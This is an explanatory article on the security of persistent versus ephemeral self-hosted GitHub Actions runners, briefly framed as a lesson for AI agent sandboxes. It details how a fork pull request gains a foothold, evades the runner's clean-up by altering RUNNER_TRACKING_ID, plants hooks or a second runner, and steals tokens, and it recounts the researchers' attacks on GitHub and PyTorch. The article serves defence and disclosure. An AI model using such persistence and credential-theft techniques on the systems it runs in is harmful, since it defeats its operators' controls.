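# Persistent and Ephemeral Self-Hosted CI Runners, and What They Suggest for AI Agent Sandboxes

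## What are persistent and ephemeral runners?

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of automatically building and testing a software project every time somebody changes its code, and a runner is the machine that does this work. Persistent runners take one job after another, for months or years, without being rebuilt. Runners that take a single job and then go out of service are usually called ephemeral. The difference matters for security because code from one job may still be on a persistent runner when the next job starts, and the next job may have passwords and keys that the earlier one didn't. Anyone who gives an AI agent a machine to run commands on must similarly choose whether to keep the machine for the next task or destroy it.

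The runners discussed here mostly serve GitHub Actions, the CI service built into the code-hosting site GitHub. In *Pricing changes for GitHub Actions*, GitHub (2025) reported that the service handled 71 million jobs a day, up from about 23 million in early 2024.

### From a proposed change to a test result

Suppose a developer fixes a bug in how a program reads dates. She makes the fix on a branch, a parallel line of work in the project's repository (the store of its code and history), and opens a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge her branch into the main code. GitHub treats the opening of a pull request as an event, and events trigger workflows. GitHub defines a workflow as an automated process described by a file in the repository. Because that file is kept with the code, anyone who can change the code can usually propose a change to the workflow too.

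This project's workflow has one job, which runs the tests. A job is a series of steps that all run on the same runner, and a runner handles one job at a time. The workflow file lists labels for the kind of machine the job needs, such as "linux" or "gpu", and GitHub looks for an idle, online runner with those labels. According to GitHub's *Self-hosted runners reference*, if no runner matches, the job waits in a queue and fails if it is still there after 24 hours.

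Before the job begins, GitHub creates a job token for it, called GITHUB_TOKEN. This credential lets the job read the code in that repository only and, if the project's settings allow it, change the code. Then the steps run in order. The first copies the code onto the runner, the next builds the program, and the last runs the tests. The tests can find the built program because the build step left it on the same disk. The maintainers see a pass or a fail beside the pull request and decide whether to merge.

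Testing needs no other credential, but releasing the fix requires a key. Once the fix is in the main code, a second workflow might use the key to upload the new version to the company's cloud account. The maintainers store the key with GitHub as a secret, and GitHub passes it to the jobs whose workflow refers to it. Any code that runs inside such a job can get at the key without exploiting a bug, because the job has to be able to read the key to use it. GitHub scrubs from memory the secrets that a workflow doesn't refer to, but according to GitHub's *Compromised runners*, a determined attacker who can run commands on the runner can harvest the job token and every secret that the workflow refers to.

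### GitHub's machines and other people's

Most projects use runners that GitHub supplies. Each one is a new virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others). The only exception GitHub lists is its smallest runner, which has a single processor and runs as a container, a lighter form of isolation, on a shared virtual machine. In *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*, the security researcher adnanthekhan quotes GitHub's assurance that it destroys the virtual machine at the end of the job. A new machine is fresh in the sense that no earlier job has run on it, though it starts from an image full of compilers and other tools, which GitHub updates weekly. The tests in the example can use whatever the build step left behind, but the next job can't, because it starts on a different machine.

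A self-hosted runner is any machine on which a project or company has installed GitHub's runner application. It can be a physical server, a rented cloud machine or a container. GitHub assigns jobs to runners, but the owner is responsible for the machine, including operating system updates.

Some teams host their own runners because of hardware. A project whose tests need a graphics processor can rent one from GitHub only on a Team or Enterprise Cloud plan, while a lab may already have one sitting idle. Other teams have tests that must reach an internal database, or company rules that forbid data from leaving the building. *Explore runners*, published by GitHub's owner, Microsoft, lists both uses. Self-hosting also allows longer jobs, which can last up to five days instead of the six hours GitHub allows on its own machines.

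Cost is another reason to use self-hosted runners. For private repositories, GitHub charges by the minute for its own machines once a free allowance runs out, whereas GitHub's *Self-hosted runners* describes the self-hosted kind as free to use, apart from the cost of the machine. GitHub announced a charge of $0.002 a minute on self-hosted runners in private repositories from March 2026, or about $86 a month for a runner working constantly, but postponed it when users objected. GitHub's standard machines are free for public repositories, so an open-source project that runs its own probably does so for the hardware or the network, or because it needs a machine bigger than the standard ones.

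### Why the default is persistent

Setting up a self-hosted runner takes a few minutes. In GitHub's *Adding self-hosted runners*, the owner opens a page of instructions, downloads the runner application, runs a script that registers the machine with GitHub, and starts the application. The script uses a registration token, which expires after an hour, to prove that the owner may add a runner. Once the application starts, the machine shows a message that it is listening for jobs.

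When a job ends, the application goes back to listening for another by default, and the machine stays as the job left it. As adnanthekhan explains, a process that a job starts in the background can keep running after the job ends, and changes to files also last, including changes to programs that later jobs will call. The standard step that copies a project's code onto the runner first cleans out the project's own folder. This removes old build files and makes the machine look cleaner than it is, but it doesn't restore the rest of the disk.

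GitHub lists as a feature of self-hosted runners that they "don't need to have a clean instance for every job execution". Microsoft's *Manage runners* contrasts this with GitHub-hosted runners, which give every job a clean instance. Keeping the same machine is convenient for a team with a slow build, because the second build can reuse what the first one downloaded. But GitHub's *Secure use reference* warns that untrusted code in a workflow can persistently compromise such a machine.

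The owner has to request a runner that takes only one job, either with an extra option at registration or through GitHub's API. Many owners won't, because the set-up works without it and, as adnanthekhan remarks, many users never change a default, particularly when the warning is in documentation they had no need to open.

### Three lifetimes

The word "ephemeral" is slippery, because three things about a runner can be short-lived and people use the one word for all of them.

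- The **machine** has a lifetime, which runs until somebody wipes it, rebuilds it or deletes it.
- The **registration** is the entry in GitHub's records that lets the machine receive jobs. The one-hour registration token limits only the time in which the owner can create that entry. The entry itself can go on for as long as the machine keeps working.
- Each **credential** has a lifetime of its own, which is how long a copy of it would still work in somebody else's hands.

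GitHub's ephemeral option limits a runner's registration to one job. After the job, GitHub removes the runner from its records but leaves the owner to wipe the machine, which the owner can automate. An "ephemeral runner" may therefore be a virtual machine that is deleted after its job, or a years-old server that registers again for each job.

For example, that server might belong to a university lab and have a good graphics card. The lab could run it in any of the ways below, and in each, exactly one of the lifetimes is short.

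| How the lab runs its server | Machine | Registration | Credential in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default set-up; jobs use only the job token | Long | Long | Short: expires with the job |
| A new single-use registration for each job, same disk every time; jobs use a stored cloud key | Long | Short: one job | Long: works until someone revokes it |
| Jobs run in a virtual machine that the lab resets to a saved copy after each one, registration included; jobs use a stored cloud key | Short: one job | Long | Long: works until someone revokes it |

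With the default set-up, a token stolen from a job no longer works once the job has finished. But if the job left a program running, that program can steal the next job's token.

Single-use registrations can make a reused machine look cleaner than it is. GitHub's records would show a new runner for every job, even though the jobs all used the same disk. In its notes on just-in-time runners, one of the two kinds of single-use runner, GitHub warns that reusing hardware for them can expose information from the environment. It recommends that owners use automation to make sure each runner starts clean.

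Resetting the virtual machine cleans the disk but leaves the cloud key valid. A malicious job can quickly send the key elsewhere, and whoever receives it can use it for months after the reset. The long registration can also cause a problem at shutdown. GitHub says that in certain cases it can't guarantee that a persistent runner won't receive a job while it is shutting down, which is one reason it recommends single-use registration to anyone who adds and removes runners automatically.

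The job token is the most tightly limited of the credentials, though its limits depend on where the job runs. According to GitHub, it expires when the job finishes or when it reaches its maximum lifetime, which is six hours on GitHub's own machines. A job on a self-hosted runner can last five days, but GitHub will refresh the token for only 24 hours. For longer jobs it suggests "a personal access token or other authentication method". A personal access token acts as a GitHub user and often outlives any job. GitHub ranks five kinds of credentials for accessing repositories from a workflow, with the job token first and personal access tokens fourth. It also tells projects never to use the older "classic" personal access tokens, which give access to every repository the owner can reach in their organisations, as well as the owner's personal ones. Teams with very long jobs therefore have a practical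 reason to put a longer-lived credential on a self-hosted runner, which is more likely to be persistent than a GitHub-hosted machine.

### Pull requests from strangers

The developer with the date bug had permission to create a branch in the repository. Most people who contribute to open-source projects don't, so they make a fork, which is their own copy of the repository under their own account. They change the code there and open a pull request from the fork. Anyone with a GitHub account can open a fork pull request on a public repository. CI runs the stranger's code before the merge so that maintainers can see whether the change works.

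When a fork pull request triggers a workflow through the ordinary pull-request event, GitHub gives the job read-only permissions and no secrets. On one of GitHub's own machines this is fairly strong protection, since the stranger's code can read a public repository, which anyone can do, and the machine is discarded after the job. The same limits apply on a persistent self-hosted runner, but they matter much less because the code can stay on the machine and wait for a job with better credentials. It can also reach whatever the machine can reach on the local network.

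An outside contributor may be able to run code on a self-hosted runner even if the project's workflows for outside contributions don't use it. For a fork pull request, GitHub takes the workflow file from the merge of the proposed change with the project's code. As adnanthekhan points out, the contributor can therefore edit the workflow file to request a runner that fork pull requests normally never use. GitHub intends it to work this way. The safeguards are the project's setting for which outside contributors need a maintainer's approval before their workflows run, and any restrictions the owner has placed on the runner. In 2023, when adnanthekhan tested this, the default setting required approval only for people who had never contributed to the project before.

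GitHub recommends using self-hosted runners only with private repositories, and Microsoft's training material says never to use them with public ones. Apache, the foundation behind many widely used open-source projects, permits its projects to run their own but doesn't recommend it, citing significant security issues. These are mostly recommendations rather than technical restrictions, but GitHub does by default prevent public repositories from using the runners in an organisation's runner group (a set of runners under shared access rules) unless someone changes the group's settings.

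Self-hosted runners are also at risk in private repositories. Anyone with read access can generally fork a private repository and open a pull request, and GitHub warns that they can compromise the runner and gain access to secrets and the job token. In a company, people with read access may include every employee and many contractors. If the whole organisation shares the runner, GitHub can send it jobs from many repositories, so the jobs of a contractor who can read only one repository may run on the same machine as jobs from all the others.

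## How does one job steal a later job's token?

A fork pull request's job normally has a read-only token and no secrets, so an outsider who wants better credentials has to steal them from later jobs on the same runner. That requires getting code onto the machine, keeping something there after the job ends, and finding the later jobs' credentials while those jobs run.

Suppose the university lab with the graphics card develops an open-source program in a public repository. Outsiders' pull requests run on GitHub's machines. The lab's own server, which uses the default set-up, runs only a nightly speed test and the job that publishes new releases. An outsider wants to slip malicious code into the next release.

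### Getting onto the machine

An outsider can edit the workflow file to request the lab's server, even though the lab never meant it to run outside contributions. Vincent (2024), in *GitHub Actions exploitation*, tried this on a public repository belonging to Scroll, a blockchain company. Scroll used a self-hosted runner for a speed test that only the project's contributors could start, by hand. Vincent added a workflow that ran on pull requests and named the same runner, and his code ran on Scroll's machine. The approach also worked on a second Scroll runner, where the runner application had been running since 2023, and on a runner that the Haskell language server, a tool for Haskell programmers, used to package its releases.

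Whether a maintainer sees the change before it runs depends on the project's approval setting. By default, only people who have never had a change merged into the repository need approval, as adnanthekhan found in 2023. A project can loosen the rule to cover only newcomers who are also new to GitHub, or tighten it to cover everyone outside the project and its organisation. GitHub warns that under the default or the looser setting, a malicious user can avoid the requirement by getting "a simple typo or other innocuous change" merged. A commit also counts if a maintainer merges it as part of somebody else's pull request. So the outsider in the example might begin by correcting a spelling mistake in the lab's instructions.

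This rule looks weak here because GitHub designed it for a different problem. GitHub (2021) introduced approval to help maintainers deal with abuse, and its documentation gives the purpose as limiting unexpected use of computing time on GitHub-hosted runners. Someone who wants free computing time has to get past the check in many repositories, and making a spelling correction in each would be a nuisance, but someone who wants one lab's release key has to get past it only once. GitHub tells owners of self-hosted runners to consider the risk of running malicious code whichever approval setting they choose.

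GitHub (2024) closed one gap by making the approval check cover the pull request's author as well as the person who triggered the event. A stranger's pull request therefore no longer skips approval when a maintainer reopens it.

The strictest setting requires a person to approve every outsider's workflow run, so its protection depends on how carefully that person reads the changes. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to inspect the proposed changes and to be especially alert to changes in the folder of workflow files. A careful maintainer at the lab would probably notice a pull request that fixes a typo and also requests the lab's server. An attack would be harder to notice if the lab already tested pull requests on that server, because the outsider could leave the workflow file alone and put the malicious code in a test, a build script or a package that the build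 downloads.

By default, an organisation's runner groups are closed to public repositories, and GitHub (2020) extended this default to existing groups. That default doesn't help here, because the lab registered its server directly with its one public repository.

In July 2026, GitHub also began to hold public-repository workflow runs that it identifies as potentially malicious until someone with write access approves them (GitHub, 2026). It was responding to attackers who used stolen GitHub credentials to add malicious workflows, though a hold might catch a suspicious fork pull request too. Nobody outside GitHub can say how often that would happen, because TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) reports that the company hasn't disclosed what it looks for or how many false alarms it expects.

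Earlier, in June, GitHub (2026) previewed rules that let administrators list who may trigger workflows and which events may do so. GitHub checks these rules before a run starts, so an outsider can't get round them by editing the workflow file. The lab could allow only its own members to trigger workflows, but it would then lose the automatic tests of outside contributions.

### Why the outsider waits for a later job

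The outsider's code is now running on the lab's server with a token that can read a public repository. If this job had valuable credentials, the outsider could take them immediately, and it would hardly matter whether the lab reused the machine.

This does happen with a different trigger, pull_request_target. Like the ordinary event, it starts a workflow when someone opens a pull request, but it gives the job the project's own token and access to its secrets. Projects use it to label or comment on outsiders' pull requests automatically. The approval setting doesn't apply to it. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, this is safe by default because GitHub takes the workflow file from the project's main code and runs nothing from the fork. It becomes dangerous when a maintainer writes the workflow to fetch and run the fork's code, often because the tests need a password.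 Using a new machine for every job doesn't protect the credentials, because any malicious code in the fork runs in the same job that has them.

GitHub has made this mistake harder to make. Its standard checkout step copies a project's code onto the runner, and the version released in June refuses to do so in the common forms of this mistake (GitHub, 2026). From December 2, public repositories can't use pull_request_target unless a policy explicitly allows it (GitHub, *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). Neither change affects the ordinary pull-request event, which the outsider in the example uses. GitHub tells projects that run pull_request_target on their own machines to make sure that the runner's environment "is not reused across GitHub Actions runs".

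So the outsider at the lab has to wait for a job started by someone trusted. GitHub explains that jobs started by a push to the repository, or by a pull request from one of its own branches, can have secrets and a token with write permission. Vincent noted that the speed test at Scroll would have supplied a token that could change the repository, because only a contributor could start the test.

Some later jobs have tokens that aren't worth stealing. In a new repository under a personal account, the job token can by default only read the code and the project's packages, and maintainers grant more permissions in the workflow file where a job needs them. The token from the lab's nightly speed test might be useless to the outsider. The release job has to be able to publish, so the outsider would wait for its token or stored key.

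The outsider can steal more tokens from a runner that a whole organisation shares, or that an enterprise shares across several organisations, because a program on it can collect a token from every repository that sends a job there.

Having several runners doesn't protect an organisation for long either. If it has five identical machines, the outsider has compromised one, and jobs are equally likely to go to any of the five, each release job has a one-in-five chance of landing on the compromised machine. The outsider needs only one release job to land there, and the chance that at least one of the next ten does is 1 − (4/5)¹⁰, or about 89%.

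### Staying after the job ends

When a job ends, the runner application tries to stop any programs that the job started and left running. It finds them using an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it starts. The runner application gives the job's programs a tracking value this way, then looks for running programs that still have it when the job ends.

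This clean-up works well for accidents, such as a test that starts a small web server and never shuts it down. It works badly against someone who wants a program to keep running after the job ends, because the job's own code can change the variable. The security company Elastic publishes a rule to help its customers detect this change. *Tampering with RUNNER_TRACKING_ID in GitHub Actions Runners* reports that attackers change the variable to escape the clean-up, and links this to Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that spread through npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. The rule can also raise false alarms, because some owners set the variable to a fixed value for their own logging. Since an ordinary set-up script may overwrite the variable, owners can't treat it as a security barrier.

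GitHub could choose a tracking method that is harder to change, but the clean-up would still run on the same machine as the code it has to remove, often with the same permissions. When Vincent listed the programs running on the second Scroll runner, the runner application and his own commands were under the same user account. A program can normally stop other programs under its own account and change that account's files, so his job could have interfered with the clean-up software. On the first Scroll runner, the account could also run any command as administrator without a password, which would have let a job change any part of the operating system.

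Running each job in a container doesn't necessarily prevent this. Vincent's job on the Haskell runner ran in a container, but he had written the workflow file, which also sets which parts of the host's disk the container can use. He gave the container the whole disk. From inside it he could list the users' home folders and the administrator's files, and he concluded that he could have installed something persistent on the host.

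Stopping leftover programs also doesn't remove leftover files, some of which can start a program again. In guidance drafted with generative AI and then reviewed by the company, Elastic advises owners investigating a tampered runner to look for new scheduled tasks, new services that start with the machine, and added remote-login keys. A scheduled task could restart the outsider's program an hour after the clean-up. With a login key, the outsider could sign in whenever the machine was reachable, without leaving a program running.

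The outsider can also let the lab's own jobs start the malicious code. If the outsider's job replaces the compiler with a version that also copies credentials, nothing suspicious is running when the job ends. The next job then starts the altered compiler, which has access to whatever that job has. The outsider can also leave a malicious file in a shared folder for a later job to process.

A job can also hide code in Git, the program that manages the repository. Git can run small scripts, called hooks, at certain moments, such as just after it puts a new version of the code in place. It keeps hooks in a hidden folder alongside the project's files, and its command for deleting leftover files doesn't touch that folder. A hook left by one job may therefore run during a later job for the same project, even though the project's own files look clean.

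A program left behind on a runner can also give the outsider continued access to the local network. *Self Hosted GitHub Runners Are Backdoors*, by the security company Praetorian, describes an attack the company carried out that began with a self-hosted runner and ended with lasting access to an organisation's internal network. At Scroll, the speed test logged in to another of the company's servers, so a program on the runner might have been able to reach that server too.

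### Finding the credentials

When the lab's release job starts, GitHub sends it a new job token and the publishing key. The job has to keep both where its own steps can use them, and the outsider's program, which has been on the server since the pull request, can search most of those places for them.

A job can look for a later job's token first in the runner's copy of the repository. The checkout step stores the token because Git needs it whenever a later step fetches more code or pushes a change to GitHub. For years, the checkout step wrote the token into the repository's settings file. In 2024, Vincent expected to be able to steal tokens from that file on both the Scroll and Haskell runners.

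Version 6 of the checkout step stores the token in a separate file in the runner's temporary folder. The code change, *Persist creds to a separate file*, leaves only a reference to that file in the repository's settings. A contributor to the Git mailing list, where Git's developers discuss changes, called this an unambiguous improvement in the normal case because the token is no longer included when a workflow saves the project's whole folder, as a download or in a cache for later jobs.

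The change makes little difference to the outsider at the lab. Git's settings still have to lead to the token so that Git can use it, and a program running under the same account can follow the reference just as easily. The new version protects a project that accidentally shares its folder, but not one with a hostile program on the machine.

Secrets such as the lab's publishing key can be in several places, depending on how the maintainers wrote the workflow. GitHub explains that if the workflow passes the key to a step as an environment variable, code in that step can read it. If the workflow inserts the key directly into a command, the runner writes the finished command, including the key, to a script on disk. Programs that use a key also hold it in memory while they work. GitHub scrubs secrets that the workflow doesn't refer to, which reduces what any one job can give away, but a program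 that stays on the machine for months will have access to the secrets of every job that runs there.

Running jobs in separate containers on one machine may not hide these things. *Secure use*, a copy of GitHub's security guidance, warns that one job can compromise a later job by reading the later job's environment variables. It also warns about the Docker socket, through which programs control Docker, a widely used container software. A job with access to the socket can inspect the other containers running on the machine and execute commands inside them.

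After obtaining a credential, the program has to send it to the outsider. GitHub automatically blanks out secrets in a job's log, but it describes this as a guard against accidents, not "a true security boundary". A program that can make an ordinary web request can send the credential to another server without using the log. Elastic advises owners to let runners connect only to GitHub, which would block the simplest route, though a build that downloads packages from elsewhere would need exceptions.

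### Why the token's short life doesn't help much

The job token expires when the job ends, which works well against a thief who finds the token later. If the lab accidentally published a folder with a token in it and somebody found it the next morning, the token would be useless. The new storage in the checkout step also addresses this kind of accident.

The outsider's program is already at the lab when GitHub delivers the token. GitHub acknowledges that an attacker can automate the theft and carry it out in fractions of a second. If the release job takes twelve minutes and the program needs a full second to find the token and send it away, the outsider still has 11 minutes and 59 seconds to use it, far more than a script needs to change a file in a repository.

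Each new job brings another token. Suppose a busier runner does 20 twelve-minute jobs a day, for a total of four hours. A program that stays on the machine and finds each token in one second has a working token for all but 20 seconds of that time. If the owner splits the same work into 40 six-minute jobs, each token lasts half as long, but there are twice as many, so the outsider loses only another 20 seconds a day. In general, if n jobs a day each last a time T and the theft takes a time d, the outsider has n × (T − d) of access a day. Shortening jobs without reducing the total work helps only when T gets close to d, which is impractical here because no useful build finishes in a second.

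An outsider who steals a token with write permission can change the project's code or its published releases, and GitHub doesn't undo those changes when the token expires. The lab would have to find and reverse them, and by then people might have downloaded the altered version.

An outsider can also use a stolen token to get more powerful credentials. To prevent endless loops, GitHub doesn't start new workflows in response to most events that a job token causes, such as a push of new code, but it makes an exception for workflows started by hand or through its API. If the stolen token's permissions allow it, the outsider can therefore start the release workflow instead of waiting for the lab to do it. GitHub then sends the release job and the publishing key to the lab's server, where the outsider's program can read the key.

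After discovering the theft, the lab would also have to replace the publishing key. But if the lab left the server as it is, the next release job would expose the new key to the same program. Elastic advises taking a tampered runner out of service, rebuilding it from a clean image, and replacing every credential that its jobs could have exposed.

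## What happened at GitHub and PyTorch?

The attack on the university lab is invented, but security researchers have carried out nearly every step of it on real projects. Adnan Khan, who blogs as adnanthekhan, did so against GitHub in July 2023. Within three weeks, he and a colleague, John Stawinski, did much the same to PyTorch, a popular open-source machine learning toolkit, and went further with the credentials they found there.

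Most of the public evidence about both attacks comes from the two men who carried them out. They worked under bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to find and report weaknesses. They stopped short of real damage, so their accounts mix what they did with what they believe they could have done. They also had a reason to emphasise the worst outcome, because a company is likely to pay more for a weakness that looks more dangerous.

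### GitHub's own reused machines

GitHub builds the images for its hosted runners from code in a public repository called runner-images. Khan found that between February and late July 2023 the repository used persistent self-hosted runners to build images nightly. GitHub was reusing these machines to build images for runners that start clean and run only one job. Its own documentation advised customers not to attach self-hosted runners to public repositories.

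A year later, in *Self Hosted GitHub Runners*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Khan and Stawinski attributed the weakness to three settings: the runner was persistent and served a public repository, the project had kept the default approval setting, and the job token or the secrets had more power than they should have. They called each one alone a gap in best practice, but the runner-images repository had all three.

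Khan created a new GitHub account on 17 July 2023 and submitted a one-character typo fix the next day. GitHub's staff merged it on 20 July. Khan wrote that they had in no way failed by doing so, which seems fair, since the fix was correct. But the merge made a three-day-old account a previous contributor, so under the default setting its workflows no longer needed approval.

On Friday 21 July, Khan opened a second pull request that edited the workflow for checking the formatting of the project's files. The workflow normally ran on a GitHub-hosted machine, and he changed it to run on the self-hosted ones. GitHub had two groups of these, one for Ubuntu and Windows images and one for macOS images, and he requested three copies of the job in each group. Jobs that arrive together should go to different machines, and Khan gained control of six.

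He opened the pull request shortly before the nightly builds were due because he wanted to be on the machines when the builds' credentials arrived. These were the passwords for some of GitHub's internal systems and a token that could change the repository.

### A second runner as the foothold

Khan didn't know where GitHub's machines were or what network restrictions GitHub had put on them, so he needed a way to control them that would work regardless. On each machine, he installed a second copy of GitHub's own runner application and registered it with a private repository he owned. The original copy still took jobs from runner-images, but Khan could now run commands on the machine by starting a workflow in his repository.

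This works on almost any self-hosted runner, because a machine that can't contact GitHub can't receive jobs. Elastic's advice to let runners connect only to GitHub would not have blocked Khan's second runner, and he could have read the stolen credentials through the same connection. However, an owner who inspects the machine can check for an extra runner application registered to somebody else's account.

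GitHub's clean-up at the end of each job would normally have stopped the second runner. Khan and Stawinski explain that the installation script prevented this by changing the tracking value that the clean-up relies on.

One of the footholds didn't last the night. On a Linux machine, a bug in Khan's script put the second runner in the project's code folder instead of the home folder. When the scheduled build started, it cleaned out the code folder as usual and deleted the runner. This routine cleaning can remove an attacker's program only if the attacker puts it in that folder. Khan wrote that he could easily have reinstalled the runner but didn't bother, because he already had enough from a machine that built macOS images.

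### What Khan took

While a scheduled build was running, Khan copied its job token from the settings file in the runner's copy of the repository. The token had full write permission, so he could use it to delete the logs of his own workflow runs. An owner investigating an attack like this therefore can't assume that the project's logs are complete.

He also copied the temporary scripts where the runner had written the build's secrets. These contained an administrator's login for vCenter, the software that GitHub used to manage the virtual machines in its private macOS cloud. Other credentials gave access to the Azure storage where the builds saved their images.

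He went no further into GitHub's network. He checked that the runner could reach the vCenter login page, but he didn't log in. The credentials would very probably have worked, since the nightly build used them.

Khan reported all this to GitHub on Saturday 22 July. GitHub acknowledged the report on Monday and began to change the repository on Tuesday. On Wednesday 26 July, Khan removed his remaining footholds after five days on one of the machines. By his account, GitHub hadn't noticed him before he reported it. But the five days don't show how long a real attacker would have kept access, because GitHub had his report for four of them.

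In November GitHub closed the report as a critical misconfiguration and paid him $20,000.

### Could he have reached every customer?

adnanthekhan (2023), in *Welcome to my blog*, reproduced the summary that he sent to GitHub. It warned that a capable attacker could have affected every customer who used GitHub's hosted runners. It also listed three kinds of harm: running code on a server in GitHub's production network, getting into sensitive user data or internal production systems, and reaching another user's data in GitHub Actions. Khan had certainly run code on GitHub's servers. He had credentials for an internal system and hadn't used them, and he doesn't report seeing any customer's data.

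His claim about every customer depends on whether malicious code could have got from these machines into the images that customers' jobs start from. Khan and Stawinski describe two ways this could have happened, one more convincing than the other.

An attacker could have poisoned the images produced by the nightly builds. When a build copied its scripts onto the compromised runner, the attacker's program could have swapped them for altered ones. Khan doesn't know whether customers' machines ever started from the images built there, and notes that only GitHub knows whether it copied them into production or had a separate internal process. One step in the workflow was named "Create release for VM deployment", which suggests production use, though it could refer to a test system.

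An attacker could also have changed the code that produces the images, which is more worrying because GitHub would presumably have used that code even if it rebuilt the images elsewhere. Khan's stolen job token had enough permission to start another workflow in the repository, which approved and merged pull requests using a GitHub employee's personal access token. Khan identified the employee from earlier approvals. He thought an attacker could either have slipped a change into a pull request that was about to be merged, or made the workflow reveal the employee's token and used it to approve other changes.

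Khan did neither, but he says he clearly could have merged any code he liked. He had good grounds for this, since he could read the whole workflow and had seen his token's permissions. He also says GitHub's staff probably wouldn't have noticed a malicious change before the next weekly release, but this is a guess based on how quickly the repository changed, and he doesn't know what internal checks GitHub made before a release. GitHub's critical rating suggests that it also thought the danger was serious, but doesn't settle whether either way would have worked.

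### PyTorch before the attack

SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* explains that PyTorch began at Meta and is now part of the Linux Foundation. Meta's bug bounty programme still handled the report about PyTorch's runners. The project had many self-hosted runners because much of its code runs only on graphics processors or other specialised hardware.

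PyTorch had deliberately made some of its runners persistent. Before the attack, Eli Uriegas, in *[skip-ci] .github*, set the project's Linux graphics machines to be reused after each job. PyTorch was short of machines, and Uriegas wrote that reuse would keep its capacity "at the expense of 'unclean' nodes". Uriegas, in *ci*, then did the same for a range of other Linux machines. That change reduced PyTorch's requests to GitHub and to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out cloud machines, when their request limits may have been delaying its jobs.

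PyTorch had also been warned directly. Earlier in 2023, a researcher named Marcus Young ran his own code on one of its runners, reported it, and received a $10,000 bounty. He didn't go on to collect credentials from later jobs, as Khan and Stawinski would. Stawinski thinks PyTorch should have locked down its runners at that point. Outsiders could still run code on several of its machines that summer.

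### Into PyTorch's runners

Stawinski described the attack in a post called *Playing with Fire*. Wiz, a security company, lists the incident as *pytorch github misconfiguration* (2024), dates the post to 11 January 2024 and classes the attack as research.

He and Khan began with public information. The logs of PyTorch's workflows contained the names of persistent runners. In several past pull requests, workflows from previous contributors had run without approval, so they inferred that PyTorch used the default approval setting. They then became contributors by correcting a typo in one of the project's text files.

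Their next pull request asked for three kinds of runner: a Linux machine with an ARM processor, an Intel machine labelled "benchmark" and a Windows machine labelled "glue-notify". They installed a second runner application on each kind, as Khan had done at GitHub. On one Linux machine, they found that they had root access, or full control of the operating system.

The name of that machine included "rocm", which is AMD's software for computing on its graphics processors. According to PyTorch's infrastructure notes, the project hosts most of its runners on AWS, but not its ROCm machines. So this was probably not one of the rented machines that Uriegas's changes covered. A project can replace a rented machine by returning it and requesting another, but it has to wipe and set up a machine it owns.

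The logs showed that one of PyTorch's regular workflows also ran on this machine, with a token that had extensive write permission. Stawinski and Khan waited for a job that hadn't come from a pull request and copied its token while the job was running. They weren't worried that the token would expire, because PyTorch had over 70 workflows and typically ran more than ten an hour.

To prove what the token could do, they edited the title of PyTorch's latest release, version 2.0.1, to end with Stawinski's name, but left the files unchanged. Stawinski says they could just as easily have uploaded a file that claimed to be a ready-to-run copy of PyTorch and written instructions telling people to install it. The token's permissions support this. It is much less clear how many people would have installed the file, because PyTorch also distributes its software through package collections such as PyPI,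 which the token couldn't access.

Stawinski says they did more than report root access to a runner because companies had often responded vaguely to such reports, since nobody could say what harm would follow. This fits Young's experience at PyTorch, where the runners were still open after the project had paid him.

### From a reused machine to a clean one

The researchers got past the job token's limits by using it to obtain longer-lived credentials from a machine they had never been on.

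A weekly PyTorch workflow used two personal access tokens belonging to the project's automated accounts, pytorchbot and pytorchupdatebot. The workflow ran on one of GitHub's own machines, so Stawinski and Khan couldn't just wait for it to run and take the tokens. But the job token they had stolen let them start workflows manually.

GitHub doesn't let a job token change workflow files, but the weekly workflow ran a script stored elsewhere in the repository, where this rule doesn't apply. The researchers created a branch, changed the script there and started the workflow on that branch. GitHub ran the job on a clean virtual machine and gave it both personal access tokens, which the altered script passed to the researchers.

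As with a badly written pull_request_target workflow, the clean machine gave no protection, because the hostile code ran in the same job as the credentials. Runner reuse still mattered to the attack as a whole, because the researchers had taken the job token from a persistent runner.

Khan had described a similar move at GitHub without trying it. He would have used a job token from a persistent runner to start a workflow that used an employee's personal token on a GitHub-hosted machine. There he would have abused the information passed to the workflow instead of a script. But the PyTorch attack shows that a job token can lead to more powerful credentials in this way, which makes his account of the danger at GitHub more believable.

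Stawinski and Khan found that the two personal access tokens gave far more access than the job token had. Together, the tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories in PyTorch's organisation, many of them private, and administrator's rights over several. The researchers then used a similar method to steal a set of AWS keys that PyTorch used for uploading releases. With these they listed the contents of PyTorch's storage, which included its releases, and confirmed that they could write to it. They doubted that an attacker could reach every user this way, as they didn't know which download sources used the copies in that storage.

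They also looked into adding code to PyTorch's main branch, which its releases are built from. PyTorch protected that branch, so neither token could change it directly. But Stawinski reasoned that pytorchbot's token could propose a change, pytorchupdatebot's token could approve it, and PyTorch's merge bot would then merge it. Earlier pull requests suggested that PyTorch's rules allowed this. The researchers didn't try it, so they don't know whether some other check would have stopped the change.

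In his post, Stawinski says they could "potentially" have added code to the main branch. Praetorian, summarizing the later DEF CON talk *Grand Theft Actions* (2024), omits "potentially" and says the attack let them contribute code directly to the main branch. The post's wording is more reliable, because the attack hadn't changed in the meantime and they had never tested that part of it.

### The dispute over whether PyTorch had fixed it

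Stawinski and Khan sent their report to Meta on 9 August 2023. Meta passed it to a product team the next day. When they asked for news a month later, Meta had no update. On 16 October, 68 days after the report, Meta told them that it considered the issue mitigated and invited them to say if they disagreed. They replied the same day, saying they disagreed.

They asked again on 1 November, and on 21 November Meta said it had contacted a member of the team. In December they sent what Stawinski calls a strongly worded message. Meta replied the same day that it believed the problem was mitigated and that the delay was about the bounty. On 15 December it awarded them $5,000, plus 10% for the late payment. It also explained its changes in more detail and offered a call, which they declined. Stawinski says they were tired of dealing with PyTorch by then.

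Khan and Stawinski waited 128 days for Meta to pay them, not much longer than the 115 days Khan had waited for GitHub. But GitHub visibly changed its repository within three days of Khan's report, while Meta took more than two months to tell Khan and Stawinski that it had dealt with the problem. PyTorch may have made changes earlier without telling them.

The payment is also oddly small. Young received $10,000 for running code on a single runner, while Stawinski and Khan received $5,500, including the extra 10%, after showing that they could access release storage and dozens of repositories. This could be because companies often pay less for weaknesses they already know about, but Stawinski doesn't report that Meta gave this reason.

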